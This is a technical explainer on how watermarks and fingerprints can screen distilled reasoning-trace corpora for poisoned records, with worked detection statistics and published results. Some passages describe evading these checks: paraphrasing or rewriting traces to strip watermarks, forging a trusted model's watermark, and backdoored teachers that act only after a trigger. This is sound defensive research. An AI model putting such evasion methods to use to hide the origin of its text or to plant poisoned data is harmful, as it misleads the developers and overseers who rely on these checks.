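*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that many later watermarks build on. Before the model chooses each token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The program adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely. The list changes with the preceding token, so the model does not visibly favour any particular word.

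The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share expected in unmarked text. The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count.

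Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 300 green tokens. Unmarked text would average 250, with a standard deviation of 13.7, so

$$z = \frac{300 - 250}{13.7} \approx 3.65$$

According to the normal curve, about 13 of 100,000 unmarked traces would score this high. The curve is an approximation, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it understates the true false alarm rate. In this example, an exact calculation gives about 19 traces. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter cutoff of z = 4, which would require 305 green tokens.

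Testing every trace for five companies' watermarks would raise the 13 false alarms per 100,000 to about 65.

### Why length helps and predictable text hurts

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. The next table shows how many marked traces would reach z = 3.65 if the watermark raised the green share from 25% to 30%, or only to 27%.

| Trace length | Flagged at 30% green | Flagged at 27% green |
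|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 2% |
| 5,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 20,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Reasoning traces are therefore good material for a watermark, since even a faint one can become obvious over 10,000 tokens.

But mathematics and code leave the model few choices of token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard C loop, `for (i=0; i<n; i++)`, where the first few tokens nearly determine the rest. A person and a model would write the same thing, and forcing a different token would break the code.

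Suppose *δ* is 2. If 100 words are equally likely, the watermark raises the chance of a green word from 25% to 71%. If one word has a 99% probability, the average chance of a green word rises only to about 26%. A 5,000-token trace in which 10% of the tokens are free choices and the rest are nearly fixed would still have a z of about 9.5. With only 1% free choices, z would be about 2.9, below the cutoff.

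Repetition causes the opposite problem, because the detector scores the same pair of tokens the same way each time. If 50 of the tokens in an unmarked 1,000-token trace come from one repeated pair that happens to be green, the trace's expected z rises from 0 to 2.7. Reasoning traces often restate the same equation, so the detector should count each repeated sequence only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend.

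### Watermarks on real reasoning traces

Newer watermarks can leave each token's average probability unchanged. The one that Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, introduce uses a key and the three preceding tokens to give each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The model picks the token with the highest value of

$$R^{1/p}$$

where *p* is the token's probability. If a token with a 60% probability gets *R* = 0.5 and one with 40% gets *R* = 0.7, their values are 0.31 and 0.41, and the model picks the less likely token. Averaged over random keys, it still picks each token at its normal rate. The detector looks for text whose tokens have unusually high values of *R*, and gives more weight to positions where the model had a real choice.

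Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems from OpenR1-Math. For each trace, they computed a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high on the watermark test. Averaged on a log scale, the p-value was about 10⁻³³ for traces with their own watermark, 10⁻¹⁴ for traces with Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and 0.4 for unmarked traces. Long mathematical traces can therefore carry a strong watermark even though many of their tokens are predictable.

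Shorter responses were harder to detect. On everyday questions in five languages, a different model averaged 240 tokens of reasoning and 150 tokens of answer, and the detector caught 63.3% of the marked responses at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The resulting likelihood ratio of 633 is far above those of the screens for poison, but it measures how well the test recognises the model's text, not how well it recognises poison.

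A company may still choose to leave its model's reasoning unmarked. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) found that a strong watermark (*δ* = 5) made the output of four reasoning models 36% to 69% longer on medical questions, partly because the models kept returning to points they had already settled. Marking only the final answer did almost no harm. Sander and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on 12 benchmarks with their gentler method. ReasonMark, introduced in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), leaves the reasoning unmarked by design, so a genuine trace from a model that uses it would fail a test for the watermark.

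### Fingerprints in style

A developer can look for fingerprints without the model owner's cooperation. The usual method is to collect text from several known models and train a classifier to tell the models apart.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to identify which of eight models wrote a response. The models came from different families and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They answered 799 open-ended prompts, and the classifier used the layout, grammar, word choice and meaning of their answers. It named the right model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

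They then had a language model paraphrase every response, and in a harsher test they also removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation and the words at the beginning and end. The table shows the rates their results imply for a screen that flags any text the classifier does not attribute to the claimed model. The calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on all eight models and that its mistakes are spread evenly.

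| Text | Accuracy | Flagged, if the claimed model wrote it | Flagged, if another of the eight did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 18.6% | 97.3% | 5.2 |
| Paraphrased | 71.9% | 28.1% | 96.0% | 3.4 |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 55.9% | 44.1% | 93.7% | 2.1 |

If another model wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 records in a corpus, the screen would find about 973 of them in the original text, but it would also flag about 18,400 genuine records.

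The same classifier is much better at checking a claim about a whole corpus. Out of 100 sampled traces, it should attribute about 81 to the named teacher if the publisher's claim is true, and about 3 if one of the other seven models wrote them all. Even for paraphrased and stripped text, the numbers would be about 56 and 6. A developer could use a small sample and a mediocre classifier to expose a publisher who lied about the teacher.

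Related models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues got 61% to 72% accuracy on pairs of Llama models, where guessing would get 50%. A classifier with 61% accuracy is nearly useless on one trace, but over 400 traces from one model it would attribute about 244 to the true model and 156 to the other, which is a clear difference. The results for students and teachers varied widely.

| Teacher and student | Accuracy |
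|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 27B and Gemma 2B | 77.9% |
| Mistral 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

This matters when a publisher claims that traces come from an expensive teacher but generates them with a cheap student of that teacher.

These tests used general text, and Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply on tasks that tightly constrain what a model can write. Mathematics might be such a task, although a long trace gives a model's habits more room to show than a short answer does. Evidence on reasoning traces is limited but encouraging. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a classifier using sequences of three to five characters separated most models' traces from a reference model's almost perfectly, and did no better than chance when comparing one model's traces with more of its own. No figures appear to have been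 published for paraphrased reasoning traces.

A classifier can also confidently attribute a trace to the wrong model when the real source wasn't in its training data, because it has to choose one of the models that were. To check a corpus, the developer should train the classifier on traces from every plausible teacher for the same kinds of questions, and include a "none of these" option.

### Fingerprints in token probabilities

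Other fingerprints come from running the text through a separate, small model. TRACE, a method from *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), records each token's rank among the small model's predictions and how uncertain those predictions were. The fingerprint describes how these values change from one token to the next.

For example, suppose one teacher's tokens have the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, and another's have 1, 6, 1, 1, 6, 1. Both use two unexpected tokens out of six, so an average over the text would not separate them, even though only the first teacher's unexpected tokens are adjacent. TRACE needs no access to the model that wrote the text, so it also works for commercial models. The paper tests it on books, which are longer and less constrained than reasoning traces.

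### Finding a passage that another model wrote

If the named teacher does not use a watermark but an attacker wrote a malicious passage with a model that does, a test of the whole trace would probably miss the passage. When 100 tokens in a 5,000-token trace are 50% green, z is only 0.8 for the whole trace but 5.8 for those 100 tokens alone.

Sander and colleagues search a document in windows of different lengths and correct for the number of windows tested. They placed 400 watermarked tokens in unwatermarked Wikipedia articles. Testing the whole document failed beyond about 4,000 tokens, but the window search still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ in documents of 12,000 tokens. It also worked when they split the watermarked text into three pieces in an 8,000-token document, but did much worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. An advertisement inserted into a chemistry trace might well consist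 of several pieces that short.

If the teacher does use a watermark, a developer can look for traces that lack it. In the textbook attack, rewriting a trace with a different model may remove most of the teacher's watermark. Suppose 99% of genuine traces pass the watermark test and almost no rewritten ones do. In the example corpus of 100,000 records, discarding every trace that fails would remove nearly all of the 1,000 poisoned records and only 990 clean ones. A failed test would have a likelihood ratio of about 100.

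That result holds only if the attacker is careless and the rewrite is thorough. If half the tokens in a 5,000-token trace kept their original context and were still 30% green, the expected z would be about 4.1, and the trace would usually pass. An attacker could also ask the named teacher to blend in the message, and the trace would then carry a full, genuine watermark. The factorial trace would also pass if the same teacher wrote both the opening and the Fibonacci solution.

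Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint can show that a trace from the named teacher is clean. A teacher with a hidden preference for owls still writes in its own style and with its own watermark, as does a teacher whose owner has degraded its traces. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish some fine-tuned models from their originals, so a fingerprint might reveal that someone altered the teacher. But a teacher that misbehaves only after a trigger could otherwise write ordinary text.

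### Removal and forgery

Small edits seldom remove a strong watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green, with *γ* = 0.5. An attacker who knows the green lists and changes 200 tokens can turn up to 400 tokens red, because each change also alters the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3. Without knowing the lists, an attacker would turn only about 200 tokens red, for a z of about 19.

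Rewriting is a greater threat. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated*, reports Anthropic's view that its watermark probably survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) also lists translating the text into another language and back as a threat. But in one experiment from *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing left a green-list watermark largely intact and reduced the accuracy of a method based on a model's internal activations. The effect of paraphrasing probably depends largely on how many of the original word sequences it keeps.

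Corpus builders also rewrite traces for innocent reasons, such as shortening them, so a missing watermark is weak evidence of tampering unless the publisher says the traces are unedited. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out, because most schemes add it during token selection rather than building it into the weights.

An attacker who wants poisoned traces to look like a trusted model's work, but cannot get that model to write them, may need to forge its watermark. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some watermarks and then copy or remove them.

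A watermark can also mislead without any attack. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that people who use Claude, Anthropic's model, to tidy or translate their own writing may end up with a watermarked document. Similarly, if a builder had Claude clean up another teacher's traces, they could carry a watermark that correctly shows Claude wrote the wording, even though the reasoning came from the other teacher.

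### Who holds the key

The owner can either publish the means of detection or keep them private and answer queries about suspect text. Publishing them lets every developer screen a corpus, but it also lets an attacker test and revise a forgery until it passes. Commercial owners have a reason to keep the key secret.

In August 2026, EU rules began to require companies to mark AI-generated text. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to comply. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, and The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reports that the watermark applies to texts longer than 200 tokens. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the same EU code of practice.

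Anthropic limits its watermark detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators and law enforcement. Businesses can get access if they need to check their own Claude outputs to comply with the law, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access. For now, a small research group that downloads a reasoning corpus may have no way to test it for Claude's watermark.

Outsiders have tried to detect watermarks without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In the test, the model copies a string of digits and then chooses a word, and the tester checks whether the digits influence the choice. The test detected no watermark in any of ten configurations.

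One possible reason is that SynthID-Text does not watermark sequences that have already appeared. If Claude's version counts sequences in the prompt, it would not watermark the text that the test asks the model to copy. Desyatirikov confirmed on a small open model that this would hide a working watermark, but could not tell whether Claude works this way.

A redesigned test found a large effect on Fable and little on two related models that had no watermark at the time. The result was still inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An open model without a watermark also produced an effect of the same size. Such a test can show only that a model uses a watermark, not whether a particular trace in a corpus carries it.

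### Watermarks that pass to a student

A student model trained on watermarked traces learns some of the watermark along with the reasoning. The favoured tokens appear slightly too often after the same preceding words, so the student becomes slightly more likely to generate them there. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive, a term that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) applied to language models.

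To test a student, the key holder feeds it marked traces, records its most probable token at each position, and counts how many of those tokens are green. With enough text, the test can detect even a tiny bias. Across 1.5 million distinct predictions with *γ* = 0.25, a green share of 25.2% would be 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 25%.

Sander and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 2,352 traces with their watermark. The test for the watermark in the student gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The student still learned from the marked traces. Its score on GSM8K rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked traces. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the signal is stronger when marked text makes up more of the training data and when the student fits that text more closely.

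An owner can also design the watermark for this purpose. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling so that it leaves a detectable habit in the student instead of harming it. With a proxy student, they change the teacher's score for each token in proportion to

$$q_t(\mathbb{1}_t - L)$$

where *q*ₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, 𝟙ₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and *L* is the total probability of all green tokens. If *L* is 0.6, a green token with a 50% probability gets a boost of 0.20, and one with 10% gets only 0.04. The method concentrates on tokens the student is likely to use anyway. At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, it gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary green list.

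*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) judges which parts of a student's reasoning came from its teacher by comparing the probabilities that different models assign to each part. The method needs no watermark and helps explain what the student learned from distillation, but it does not identify bad records.

### Detecting distillation data from token probabilities

Sometimes an investigator suspects that a student trained on certain questions but does not have the traces. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, have the student answer a question by always choosing its most likely token. A student is usually more confident at the start of its answer if it trained on that question. They score the first 300 tokens with

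$$\text{score} = \text{average of } (1 - p_i)^{0.6}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the student's probability for token *i*, and the average leaves out tokens with a probability of exactly 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9 score 0.13, and three with 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 score 0.32. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data.

The next table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a question from the training data scores lower than one outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

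| Training data | Student | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 32B | 0.918 | 47.0% |
| LIMO (817 mathematics records) | 32B | 0.728 | 33.5% |
| s1K questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 32B | 0.649 | 11.0% |
| s1K questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 14B | 0.562 | 9.0% |
| 10,000 records from OpenR1-Math | 7B | 0.665 | – |

Good results depend on repeated training. For a 7-billion-parameter student trained on s1K, the AUC was 0.855 after five passes but only 0.579 after three. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the AUC for the 32-billion-parameter student from 0.918 to 0.691.

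The method does not show who wrote a trace or whether it is poisoned, but a related test could help a developer who has found a poisoned corpus and wants to know whether a possible teacher trained on it. Having the complete records makes this task much easier. Using both question and response, Zhang and colleagues detected 97% of the training records at a 1% false alarm rate by comparing the text's perplexity before and after converting it to lower case. The developer would need the teacher's token probabilities, and a teacher that had trained on the poisoned records only once might be much harder to detect than a student that had trained on them five times.
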